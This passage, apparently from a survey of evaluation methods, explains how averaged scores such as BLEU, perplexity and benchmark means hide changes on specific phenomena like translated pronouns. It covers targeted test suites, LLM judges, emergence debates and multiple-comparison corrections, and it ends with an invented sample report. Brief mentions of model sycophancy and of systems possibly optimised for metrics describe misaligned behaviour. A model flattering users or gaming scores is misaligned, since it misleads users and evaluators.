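The experiment shows that people can see the breaks and that ESA scores did not reflect them, but the reason is less certain. The ten translators had instructions to mark inconsistent terms, names and politeness levels and to lower the score for them, with a Korean example of each. They may still have overlooked the inconsistencies while checking one segment after another, or noticed them and thought them unimportant. The people who spotted the mixed passages were researchers in the field, who saw two versions side by side and were asked about consistency.

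The researchers also argue that annotators used context when it was coherent. Scores for isolated segments explained 52% of the variation in the mixed scores but only 20% in the coherent ones, which suggests that annotators judged the mixed segments more or less in isolation. But a system's segments were spread over several mixed documents, and so probably over several annotators. Averaging out differences in the annotators' strictness could also have produced the closer match.

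The study covers one language pair and one rating method, and 45% of the annotations come from two literary documents. The most important limit here is that mixing breaks consistency without creating wrong pronouns. It might create them in German, if one system's *Klinik* came before another's *es*, but Korean has no grammatical gender. A wrong pronoun can also change what a sentence means, so annotators may penalise it more readily than a change in politeness. The experiment therefore shows that giving annotators the whole document does not guarantee that their ratings reflect how its sentences fit together, but it does not show that human ratings miss better pronouns.

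### Asking raters about the phenomenon

Evaluators can ask people directly whether a system's pronouns are acceptable. Guillou and Hardmeier had French speakers judge 250 pronouns from PROTEST, a test suite for this purpose. The judge looks at one pronoun in context and decides whether its translation is acceptable. Since the judge can see which noun the system chose, *sie* after *Klinik* counts as correct whatever pronoun the reference uses.

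Amrhein and colleagues took their pronoun examples from a similar English–German set, made for WMT in 2018. It has 200 examples of "it" and "they". Sixteen systems translated them, and people judged the translations as good or bad. One judgement per translation makes 3,200, about a sixth as many as the annotations in the mixed-document experiment, and all of them concern pronouns. But the judges assess only what the evaluator thought to ask about.

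In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), the annotator marks errors of every kind and gives each one a category and a severity. A formula turns these into a score, whereas in ESA the annotator chooses the score. For the 2021 WMT annotations, annotators were instructed to pay particular attention to the document context.

MQM also gives a wrong pronoun much more weight than BLEU does. A major error typically adds 5 points. If annotators treated each wrong pronoun in the worked example as a major error, 60 corrections would remove 300 points, or 0.1 per sentence. The best system on Chinese–English talks in 2021 averaged 1.65 error points per sentence, so the improvement would be about 6% for a system at that level, compared with 0.3% in BLEU. Other differences could still hide this improvement, but an evaluator could also count the pronoun errors, which would fall from 90 to 30.

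This requires a category for pronouns. Amrhein and colleagues added one under mistranslation, while Thellmann and colleagues count pronoun errors under fluency and style. The total for either broad category would combine the drop from 90 to 30 with changes in other errors. Nobody has repeated the mixed-document experiment with MQM, and the researchers who ran it leave open whether explicit categories for discourse errors would help.

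### Asking language models specific questions

Evaluators can also use language models to answer specific questions, at a much lower cost. Mohammed and colleagues used one as a judge alongside human annotators who looked for particular discourse phenomena. *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* uses Gemini 3 Flash to give each translation a general rating and a separate score for how well it suits the intended audience, so that neither score hides an improvement in the other.

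The general ratings from that judge correlated with human ratings at 0.73 or more in all five languages tested, and above 0.86 in French and Indonesian. Two human annotators using ESA typically correlate with each other at about 0.48. These figures come from different texts, so they do not prove that the model is more reliable than a person. They also measure agreement only on overall quality, and a judge could agree with people about that while often being wrong about pronouns.

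*Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports a study that included long texts in 70 language pairs. On some tasks, language models agreed with people as well as people agreed with each other. But the models had trouble with minor errors and with marking the rarer error categories. Agreement among the human annotators was also low.

Telling a judge which qualities to look for may not be enough. FALCON had nine discourse criteria and still gave mixed documents the same scores as coherent ones. *DiscoX* (2025), a benchmark for translating long expert texts, warns that a single language model may not accurately cover every aspect of such a text. A question about one marked pronoun is much narrower, and GPT-4o's 97% on the pairs by Bawden and colleagues suggests a good model can answer it. An evaluator can first test such a judge on pronouns that people have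 marked as right or wrong, preferably in translations by the kind of system being evaluated.

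## The same effect in perplexity and benchmark averages

Like BLEU, any average over mixed items can hide a large gain on a specific phenomenon. This includes the averages researchers use to compare language models.

### How much one part can move an average

The earlier formula for a subset's effect on a COMET score extends to any number of parts. If part i of a test set makes up a share wᵢ of the items and its score changes by Δᵢ, the average changes by

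Δ = Σ wᵢΔᵢ

For example, 20 questions in a test of 1,000 might require a particular skill. If a model's accuracy on them rises from 20% to 80%, it gets 12 more questions right, and its average rises by 1.2 percentage points. If it also gets 12 more of the other 980 questions wrong, the average doesn't change.

BLEU follows this rule only approximately, because it is not an average of sentence scores. If the output length stays the same, small relative changes in the parts still roughly add up, but each part is weighted by its share of the matched n-grams rather than its share of the sentences. The brevity penalty depends on total length, so extra words in one article can make up for missing words in another.

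### Perplexity and distant text

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts a text. For a text of n tokens (words or pieces of words), x₁ to xₙ, it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

A model that gave every token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, and lower is better. The logarithm of perplexity is the average negative log probability of the tokens, so the rule above applies to it. Suppose 1% of the tokens in a long report depend on something many pages earlier, and a better model raises their probability from 5% to 50%. The average falls by only 0.023, and perplexity falls from 8 to about 7.8.

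A model can have low perplexity on long texts without being able to handle them, because nearby words are enough to predict most tokens. *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* (2024) found that Llama 2, which can take in only 4,096 tokens at a time, had a perplexity comparable to that of models built for much longer texts. Yet researchers have often used low perplexity as evidence that a model can handle long texts.

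In *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested whether the averaging was the cause. They used LongEval, a task in which the model must find a number in a named line of a long prompt. Most of the expected answer repeats the wording of the question, and only the number depends on that line. For two models, perplexity on the number was closely related to accuracy across prompt lengths, while perplexity on the rest of the answer was almost unrelated to it.

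In ordinary text nobody has marked such tokens, so Fang and colleagues looked for them with the long-short difference, or LSD. This is P-CXMI applied to distant text: a token's log probability given all the earlier text, minus its log probability given only the last K tokens. In a collection of government reports, fewer than 10% of tokens had an LSD above 2. Their measure, LongPPL, works as follows:

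1. A strong model calculates the LSD of every token, with K set to 4,096.
2. The program keeps a token if its LSD is above 2, meaning that the distant text makes it at least 7.4 times as probable, and if its probability with the full text is above about 14%. The second condition removes tokens that are hard to predict even with all the context.
3. The program calculates the tested model's perplexity on the remaining tokens only.

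Fang and colleagues calculated perplexity and LongPPL on 50 government reports for a range of models and compared them with the models' scores on three long-context benchmarks. A good measure should have a correlation near −1 with those scores, since lower perplexity is better.

| Measure | LongBench | LongEval | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | −0.18 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| LongPPL with gradual weights | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 |
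| LongPPL | −0.96 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

The version with gradual weights keeps every token but counts those with a high LSD more heavily. It did much worse, probably because ordinary tokens are so numerous that they still dominate the average.

LongPPL needs a capable model to choose the tokens. An 8-billion-parameter model did this about as well as a 72-billion-parameter one. But when each tested model chose its own tokens, the measure no longer separated good models from bad ones.

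A training experiment gives further evidence that these tokens matter. Fang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on long books, once with the usual loss and once with extra weight on tokens that benefited from distant text. After 200 steps, accuracy on LongEval was 24% with the usual loss and 46% with the extra weight. The gain was only two points when they trained on scientific papers instead.

LongPPL is a specialised measure and can be worse than ordinary perplexity on short texts. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) tried it on chains of written reasoning that were too short for distant text to matter, and its correlations were 0.60 and 0.62, compared with 0.82 for ordinary perplexity.

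### Models with nearly equal averages

A benchmark average can also make different models look alike. *Unearthing Skill-Level Insights for Understanding Trade-Offs of Foundation Models* (Moayeri, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) reports that the overall accuracies of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 12 benchmarks were within 0.4 points of each other.

To find out which skills the benchmarks tested, the researchers had GPT-4o write a step-by-step solution to each of about 46,000 questions and name the skill used in each step. They then grouped the questions by skill across benchmarks, which gave them over 300 "skill-slices" of at least 100 questions each.

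Gemini was 18 points more accurate than the average of the other two models at computing molar mass and 19 points less accurate at applying constitutional law. GPT-4o was about 17 points better at identifying traffic signals. An 18-point gain on a slice of 100 questions would raise the average over all 46,000 questions by 0.04 points.

GPT-4o's labels seem reliable. Three other models rated 94.1% of a sample as relevant, and people rated 95.7% of a smaller sample as relevant. The share was about the same when GPT-4o had answered the question wrongly. But many questions need several skills, so a low score on the questions labeled with one skill may come from another skill that they often require.

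Chance is also likely to exaggerate the largest differences among hundreds of slices. Moayeri and colleagues therefore checked whether the differences held for other questions. They sent each question to the model that had done best on the relevant skills across the other questions. This raised overall accuracy by about three points over any single model, so at least some of the differences were real.

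They also found that, for each model, accuracy by skill on a text-only benchmark correlated at 0.79 or more with accuracy by skill on benchmarks that include images. This is weaker evidence for differences between models, since skills that are hard for every model would produce the same correlation.

### Sudden gains within a smooth average

As language models get larger, their average loss, the logarithm of perplexity, falls smoothly. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud et al., 2023) proposes that this smooth curve could be the sum of many sudden gains. In its model, a network either has or lacks each separate piece of knowledge or skill, called a quantum, and learns the most frequently useful quanta first.

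Suppose a randomly chosen prediction needs the k-th quantum with probability pₖ, and that pₖ is proportional to k^−(α+1), so each quantum is somewhat rarer than the one before. Let the loss on such predictions be b before the network learns the quantum and a afterwards. After n quanta, the average loss is

Lₙ = Σ apₖ (for k ≤ n) + Σ bpₖ (for k > n)

Lₙ is a weighted average in which one part at a time drops from b to a. For large n, Lₙ − a is approximately proportional to n^−α, a smooth curve like those researchers observe.

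Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on a toy task with 500 subtasks. In each subtask, the network had to learn whether the sum of three specific bits, out of 100, was odd or even. With α set to 0.4, the most common subtask makes up about 35% of the examples and the hundredth most common about 0.05%. Networks learned individual subtasks suddenly, while the average loss fell smoothly. When a network goes from guessing to perfect accuracy on the hundredth most common subtask, its average accuracy rises by only about 0.03 percentage points.

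The evidence from real language models is less clear. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss on about 10 million tokens for Pythia, a family of open models of different sizes. On some tokens the loss dropped abruptly at one model size, but on most it fell at several sizes. They suggest that predicting the latter requires several quanta, but acknowledge that the underlying learning may be gradual. They had only one training run for each size, so some of the abrupt drops may be due to chance.

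*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model accurately predicts how loss falls with the number of parameters but usually underestimates how fast it falls with training steps. The model shows that sudden gains can add up to a smooth average, but it is not an established account of how language models learn.

*Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (Michaelov and Arnett, 2025) uses ten training runs for each model size to test whether small models prefer the right verb form in sentences such as "The athletes near the bike know". Early in training, the models nearly always preferred "is" to "are", so they were right about singular subjects and wrong about plural ones.

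Accuracy then rose sharply for plural subjects, except when a singular noun came just before the verb. At the same time, it fell sharply for singular subjects followed by a plural noun, as in "The athlete near the bikes is". The models had apparently begun to match the verb to the nearest noun. Because the gains and losses partly cancelled, average accuracy rose only gradually and showed little of this change.

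### Jumps created by all-or-nothing scoring

A score can also make gradual progress look sudden. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it but smaller ones do not, and so it could not be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many reported cases resulted from how the models were scored.

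Suppose a model has to write a five-digit answer and scores 1 if every digit is right and 0 otherwise. If it gets each digit right independently with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵.

| Each digit right | Whole answer right | Average number of wrong digits |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 70% | 17% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5 |
| 98% | 90% | 0.1 |

The number of wrong digits falls steadily, but the share of fully correct answers stays low for a long time and then rises steeply. Multiple-choice accuracy can also rise abruptly, because a question is scored as correct as soon as the right answer becomes the most probable option, however small the change in probability.

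Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on arithmetic with OpenAI's GPT-3 family. When they scored the same outputs by the number of wrong tokens, the apparent jumps became smooth improvements. When they generated more test questions, even the small models performed better than chance. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under exact-match or multiple-choice scoring. That share may partly reflect how often researchers use these two metrics, so the rescored outputs are better evidence.

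The argument also applies to contrastive pronoun tests, where an item flips from wrong to right if the correct pronoun's probability rises from 45% to 55% against a single alternative. Many such flips could produce a large gain in accuracy from a small change in the model. In a generative test, however, a corrected pronoun is a real improvement even if its probability changed little, because readers see only the pronoun the system writes.

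### Checking whether a jump is real

The most direct check is to rescore the same answers with a continuous measure, such as the probability of the correct answer. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) did this for two sets of exam-style questions, MMLU and C-Eval. Performance stayed at the level of guessing until the model's training loss fell below a certain value, then improved. The threshold was the same for accuracy, the probability of the correct choice, and the Brier score (the squared error of the predicted probabilities), so scoring cannot explain every jump.

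Repeating the training shows whether a jump depends on chance. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 small models of each size to add numbers, then tested them on longer numbers than they had trained on. At many sizes, the models split into a group that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed. The split remained when the researchers used a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token of the answer.

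The share of successful models rose gradually with size, although the most common result changed abruptly. A researcher who trains one model of each size may therefore see a jump at a size that depends partly on luck. An average over runs can also mislead, because hardly any of the models may perform near it.

Zhao and colleagues found a similar split in a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, after resetting its last layer and retraining it 80 times. When 10% of the training data came from MMLU, some versions scored near 0% because they failed to give valid multiple-choice answers, while the others scored 25% or more. The gap was largely due to whether a version had learned the answer format. The versions did not fall into two groups by their loss on the training text, so the average loss hid this difference.

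Researchers can also intervene inside the model. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) found sharp gains even in the probability of the correct token. The researchers could produce an ability before it appeared naturally by patching a few attention heads, which means replacing their output while the model runs. This is good evidence that the gain came from a specific change in the model.

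*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking a claimed jump against different metrics, data subsets and prompts, and against the internal mechanism. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026), the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all, and it is still unclear which jumps in behaviour reflect real changes in internal mechanisms.

The dispute matters for AI safety. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that specific capabilities can appear unpredictably while overall performance improves steadily, which makes it hard to plan for dangerous capabilities. It adds that experts disagree about how unpredictable these jumps are. In its example, models improved sharply at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step, so a change in how people use a model can also produce a jump.

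### Searching for hidden differences automatically

Most of these studies required someone to decide which skill to examine. Several recent methods search for groups of examples without such a list.

*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) looks for groups of examples on which a model improves at the same point in training. Its method, POLCA, splits the change in loss on each example into contributions from different directions of change in the model's parameters, then groups examples whose contributions follow similar curves over training.

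Researchers tested POLCA on a small model learning to add three-digit numbers. Grouping the ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions but did not isolate carrying, because at most about half of the examples in any group involved a carry. POLCA found a group in which 97% did. It also found groups based on grammar in a small model trained on Wikipedia, but the calculations require a lot of computation and the researchers have not tried it on large models.

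*BehaviorBox* (2025) compares two finished models. It groups passages by their content and the probabilities the models assign to them, then describes each group where one model does better. Among versions of Llama 2 and OLMo 2, it found differences on archaic spelling and dialogue. Models trained for chat did better on dialogue.

Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, use sparse autoencoders, networks that break down a model's internal activity into recognisable concepts. They score models on each concept and look for concepts that a benchmark should test but hardly covers. On five open models and over a dozen benchmarks, the method found both new weaknesses and known ones, such as sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The search for missing concepts is particularly useful because breaking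 down a benchmark's results can't reveal a weakness it never tests.

Evaluators need new examples to confirm any differences found this way. A method that groups examples by a model's internal activity may also miss distinctions the model has not learned.

An average can also hide which prompts cause a model to fail. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) considers safety tests in which evaluators sample only a few answers to each prompt. These tests may estimate the overall failure rate well but miss many of the risky prompts. A prompt that causes a failure 5% of the time will produce three safe answers in a row about 86% of the time. The study found that the content of the prompts helped predict which ones would fail later, even among prompts with the same number of failures so far. Evaluators can therefore find more hidden failures by using their remaining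 tests on prompts with a higher predicted risk instead of repeating every prompt equally.

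## Reporting results by phenomenon alongside the overall score

A search for hidden differences between two systems can produce hundreds of results, far more than anyone can weigh when choosing between them. Evaluators therefore have to decide which results to publish beside the overall score, and how to keep that choice fair.

### What separate results add

Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023), in *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, argue that researchers should break down performance by any feature of the task likely to affect it. In their main example, a system classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy, but it was wrong about 34.5% of women with darker skin and only 0.8% of men with lighter skin. The overall score also depends on the mix of faces, so testing only light-skinned faces would raise it sharply without any improvement in the system.

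Outsiders can break down a system's results by phenomenon only if they have the result for each test item. Burnell and colleagues cite an analysis that found only 4% of papers at leading AI venues fully reported their results.

Some serious translation errors are so rare that an ordinary test set may not contain any. In January 2021, for example, Google's system translated a reminder to stay "6 feet apart" into German as *6 Meter*. To count such errors, *SALTED* (Raunak, Post and Menezes, 2022) uses programs called detectors, which compare a translation with its source and need no reference. One looks for a number followed by a unit and checks that the German has an accepted translation of that unit. Others look for wrong currencies, numbers and web addresses, missing content, and hallucinations, meaning output with no basis in the source.

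They refined each detector until people confirmed all 100 alarms in a random sample. The first version of the unit detector was right only 72% of the time, partly because it wrongly flagged translations of idioms such as "missed by a mile". The strict rules also missed many errors, so the counts are minimums.

The researchers then trained three English–German systems on the same data, filtered in different ways, and ran the detectors on translations of a million sentences.

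| Measure | Unfiltered data | Standard filtering | Filtering with the detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 32.4 | 31.4 | 32.9 |
| COMET | 42.1 | 38.1 | 45.8 |
| Missing content | 742 | 309 | 365 |
| Hallucinations | 37 | 0 | 8 |
| Wrong numerical values | 1,000 | 503 | 429 |
| Wrong units | 141 | 151 | 126 |

BLEU and COMET both score the unfiltered system higher than the one with standard filtering, although the unfiltered system left out content more than twice as often. On a test set of 3,000 sentences, the detectors would find about two such omissions from the unfiltered system and one from the other, too few for even a careful reader to tell the systems apart. The last column is weaker evidence for the detectors, because the same programs selected the training data and counted the errors.

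Raunak and colleagues also used the counts when repairing errors. They generated sentence pairs with correctly translated units and trained the standard system further on 20,000 of them, mixed with ordinary data. Unit errors in 100,000 sentences fell from 19 to 2, while BLEU stayed at 31.4.

### Test suites at WMT

WMT lets outside researchers run such tests on all its participating systems. They choose a phenomenon and submit source texts, which the organisers add to the general test set. The systems translate everything, and the researchers get back the translations of their own texts to score however they like. In 2026 this took six weeks. WMT (2025) calls this an "unshared task" because every group tests something different. In its call for test suites, WMT (2026) warns that misleading translations surrounded by good ones can become "hidden in the average".

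The 2025 results support that warning. Human translations reached the top group in only six of the 15 language pairs with human evaluation, so in the other nine, annotators rated at least one system above the human translator. Yet Kocmi and colleagues report that leading systems in six test suites still had trouble with non-standard input, complex sentences, specialist terms and, in some language pairs, gender. The suites also showed clear progress in inclusive language and some specialised fields.

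Overall scores also become less informative as errors become rarer. *North Small Translate* (2026), which presents a Cohere translation model, describes a human evaluation of one strong system on the WMT test sets from 2024 and 2026. The system had nearly solved the 2024 set for languages with plenty of training data. The paper warns that differences in xCOMET scores on such a set depend more on the metric's bias toward certain words than on actual errors. The evaluations took place in different months with somewhat different annotators, so the comparison between years is approximate.

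### The case for the overall score

An overall score roughly weights each problem by how often it occurs. A new system could correct all eight or so noun-related pronoun errors in Voita and colleagues' 2,000 subtitle pairs and still be worse for viewers if it mistranslated 1% of the other sentences.

Anyone choosing one system must combine the results. With a table of 20 phenomena, they have to decide how many wrong pronouns are as bad as one missing clause, and can easily choose weights that favour the system they already prefer. A standard score fixes the weights beforehand, even if they are crude.

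Adding up the results of a test suite does not solve this, because the total depends on how many items each category has. Popescu-Belis (2019), in *Context in Neural Machine Translation*, discusses a comparison of seven English–German systems on 777 items, 529 of which tested verb tense, aspect or mood. The winner was surprising, probably because every item counted equally. Google's neural system was best in most categories and would probably have won if every category had counted equally.

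It is also harder to select a favourable overall score when everyone uses the same test set and metric, but this protection is incomplete. In WMT's 2025 automatic rankings, the Shy-hunyuan-MT system came first in all but one language pair, but human annotators rated it considerably below the best systems. Optimising a system for the metrics could produce this pattern, although there may be other reasons.

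### Why a correlation of 0.91 does not settle the matter

The best evidence for relying on BLEU comes from *A Pronoun Test Suite Evaluation of the English–German MT Systems at WMT 2018* (Guillou, Hardmeier and colleagues, 2018), whose suite Amrhein and colleagues later drew on. Across the 16 systems, the number of correct pronouns correlated with BLEU at 0.912. A program approved 1,150 of the translations because they matched the reference, and trainee translators judged the other 2,050.

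The published counts reproduce that figure, but they also show that it comes from the wide range in system quality. The systems scored from 10.5 to 33.2 BLEU, and the two lowest were trained without any translated texts. A system that can barely translate will also get most pronouns wrong. The table gives the correlation with BLEU for smaller groups of systems, calculated from the same counts.

| Systems | All 200 pronouns | 50 cases of "it" with an antecedent in another sentence |
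|---|---|---|
| All 16 | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| Without the two lowest | 0.80 | 0.17 |
| The nine above 30 BLEU | 0.04 | 0.19 |

These low correlations do not prove that BLEU overlooked real differences. The nine best systems translated between 140 and 157 pronouns correctly, and equally good systems could differ that much by chance. The program's approvals also add some error. People who checked a sample accepted 86.6% of the approvals overall, but only 55.2% where "it" was a subject with an antecedent in another sentence. The table does show that the 0.91 comes mainly from comparing good systems with bad ones.

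Developers usually compare similar systems, and a correlation across many systems hardly changes when two of them differ greatly in one ability. Suppose a 17th system had the same 32.6 BLEU as the system with the most correct pronouns, but got 190 right instead of 157. The correlation would still be 0.87. A correlation this high is therefore compatible with Post and Junczys-Dowmunt's two systems, which had equal BLEU and very different pronoun accuracy.

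Guillou and colleagues also advise caution about their correlation because the suite is small and some systems do not fit the pattern. One online system scored 18.8 BLEU but translated 128 pronouns correctly, one more than a system that scored 28.5 BLEU.

### Favourable choices and lucky results

Evaluators who report by phenomenon can choose the phenomenon with the most favorable result. For example, according to Popescu-Belis, a context-aware system that Elena Voita and others built in 2018 gained 1.2 BLEU on sentences with a pronoun whose antecedent was in the previous sentence, and 4.8 BLEU on sentences where "it" had a feminine antecedent. An English–German version of the same design gained only two points of accuracy on ContraPro. Each result is legitimate, but a reader who saw only the 4.8-point gain would expect far too much of the system.

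Picking out the largest gain can also make a chance difference look like a real improvement. Suppose an evaluator tests two systems that are equally good on each of ten phenomena, using 150 items per phenomenon, and exactly one system is right on 40 of the 150 items for each phenomenon. The difference in accuracy on each phenomenon then has a standard error of about four percentage points, and the largest of the ten gains will average about 6.5 points by chance alone.

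Significance tests do not prevent this unless the evaluator corrects for the number of tests. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level and no real differences, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. For 20 tests, each result must reach the 0.25% level, which raises the threshold for McNemar's χ² from 3.84 to about 9.1. The earlier example of 25 corrected and 10 spoiled pronouns had a χ² of 6.4, so it would no longer be significant.

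That correction can reject many real gains. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of false findings among the significant ones:

1. Sort the p-values of all m tests from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the k-th smallest with 0.05 × k/m.
3. Find the largest k whose p-value is no higher than that limit, and accept that result and all those before it.

Neither correction works if the evaluator runs 20 tests and reports only three. Burnell and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the important features in advance where possible, correcting for multiple comparisons, and publishing the result for every item. An unexpected difference is still worth reporting as a hypothesis, but it needs to be tested again on new items.

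### Training towards the test

Developers can also improve a targeted score while making the rest of the translation worse. In *Pronoun-Targeted Fine-tuning for NMT with Hybrid Losses*, researchers selected about 295,000 training pairs in which a German–English system had mistranslated a pronoun, then continued training the system in several ways. Pronoun F1 is an F-measure based on the pronouns that match the reference.

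| Further training | BLEU | Pronoun F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.64 | 69.55 |
| Only the selected pairs | 30.43 | 71.02 |
| Selected pairs alternating with two copies of the full data | 31.56 | 71.35 |
| Only the full data | 31.53 | 69.77 |

Training on the selected pairs alone raised the pronoun score by about 1.5 points but lowered BLEU by 1.2, which someone who saw only the pronoun score would have missed. Adding the full data recovered nearly all of the lost BLEU and kept the pronoun gain. The developers needed both scores to find out that they could avoid the trade-off.

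A change that improves one phenomenon can also make a closely related one worse without affecting BLEU. When Stojanovski and colleagues weakened a model's preference for *es*, its ContraPro accuracy rose, but the model became much worse at translating sentences where "it" refers to an event. A report on pronouns with noun antecedents should therefore also include results for sentences where *es* is correct for another reason, such as referring to an event.

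Test items may also have leaked into a model's training data. This is especially likely with older suites, and WMT publishes all the source sentences in its suites. For the 2025 general test set, the WMT organisers used recent texts where they could, such as news articles from that February. Evaluators can do the same for a phenomenon by running a tagger such as MuDA on new documents. If a model does much better on old public items than on similar new ones, it may have memorised the old items, though the new ones could also be harder.

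A suite also covers only the problems its makers thought of, and random sampling doesn't guarantee better coverage. *TACTICS* (2026) points out that benchmarks that take their sentences from a source such as Wikipedia contain whatever phenomena happen to be there. It instead samples a corpus so that the test set covers a list of phenomena drawn from a style guide. This makes the coverage explicit, but the test can still miss problems that the style guide omits, which is another reason to keep an overall score and have people read some ordinary output.

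### How much such errors matter to users

A wrong pronoun may slightly annoy a reader or change what the reader does. In *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (June 2026), Mohammed, Naszadi and Niculae tested this by giving people and language models a task that depended on the translation.

In the first experiment, four language models translated 360 short English passages into Arabic, Russian and Romanian. Each passage was about one person, such as an architect discussing "her" career. Native speakers counted the people in each translation. The table gives averages over the three languages, calculated from the published scores.

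| Translation model | COMET-QE | Correct counts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.7 | 77.6% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 82.8 | 79.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 82.5 | 88.0% |
| EuroLLM 22B | 83.4 | 78.4% |

EuroLLM had the highest COMET-QE score, but readers miscounted the people in its translations about twice as often as in Gemma's, usually because a change of gender mid-passage made one person seem like two. Some of these changes may be normal usage, since some languages allow a masculine job title for a woman. The experiment included no human translations, so it is unclear how often readers would miscount with those.

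A mistranslated pronoun can have serious consequences. Mohammed and colleagues cite news reports of asylum applications that failed after machine translation turned "I" into "we", which made it seem that more than one person was applying.

Their second experiment used Welfare Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate and earn points for holding territory with few military units. Copies of one language model played all seven countries in each of 75 games. Four wrote in English and three in German, French or Arabic, and one of five translation models translated the messages between the two groups.

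Games in which the translator often added a phrase such as "here is the translation" had much lower COMET-QE scores (correlation −0.93), but no more failed orders than others (0.03). Mistranslating "disarmament" as its opposite was almost uncorrelated with COMET-QE scores (0.08), but games with more of these errors had more failed orders (0.32) and more clashes between units (0.34). The last two correlations remained significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

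These correlations are modest and do not show that the errors caused the clashes. The calculation pools three languages, so a language with more of these errors may have had more clashes for other reasons. The players' average welfare also changed little with translation. The counting experiment is stronger evidence, because the readers' mistakes followed directly from the wording. Neither experiment involved people using translation for their own purposes, so it remains uncertain how much harm a wrong pronoun does in everyday use.

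### A sample report

The following report uses made-up figures to compare two invented English–German systems. Alder is the current sentence-level system, and Birch is a context-aware replacement. The evaluators chose five phenomena before either system translated the test texts.

On 3,000 ordinary sentences, Alder scores 32.4 BLEU and Birch 32.6. The difference is +0.2, with a 95% interval from −0.4 to +0.8.

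The table's frequencies come from those 3,000 sentences, and its accuracies come from larger targeted sets in which each item is from a different document. Changes are in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Phenomenon | Cases per 1,000 sentences | Items tested | Alder | Birch | Change | Birch without context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It" with a noun antecedent in an earlier sentence | 20 | 600 | 45% | 72% | +27 (+23 to +31) | 46% |
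| Formal or informal "you" | 15 | 400 | 70% | 79% | +9 (+5 to +13) | 71% |
| Omitted verbs | 2 | 200 | 20% | 25% | +5 (−1 to +11) | 21% |
| Consistent names | 40 | 500 | 88% | 87% | −1 (−4 to +2) | 87% |
| "It" without a noun antecedent | 25 | 400 | 96% | 91% | −5 (−8 to −2) | 91% |

The evaluators also ran a detector for missing content on 500,000 other sentences. It found 120 cases in Alder's translations and 310 in Birch's, a difference of 190 (95% interval 149 to 231).

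After a Bonferroni correction for the five tests, the two gains at the top of the table and the loss at the bottom are significant. Both gains depend on context from earlier sentences and almost disappear without it. The loss is the same without context, so it probably comes from Birch's training, which may have weakened its preference for *es*.

Multiplying each change by how often the phenomenon occurs shows what a reader would notice. In 1,000 sentences, Birch gets about 5.4 more pronouns with noun antecedents right, but 1.25 fewer of the other kind. Across all five phenomena, the net gain is about five cases per 1,000 sentences. By the earlier estimate, this would raise BLEU by only about 0.03, so BLEU would be unlikely to detect the gain even on a much larger test set.

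But Birch also has about 0.4 more detected omissions per 1,000 sentences, or one extra omission for every 14 cases it improves. A subtitling company might accept that trade-off, but a publisher of medicine leaflets would have good reason to keep Alder until the developers had fixed Birch's omissions.
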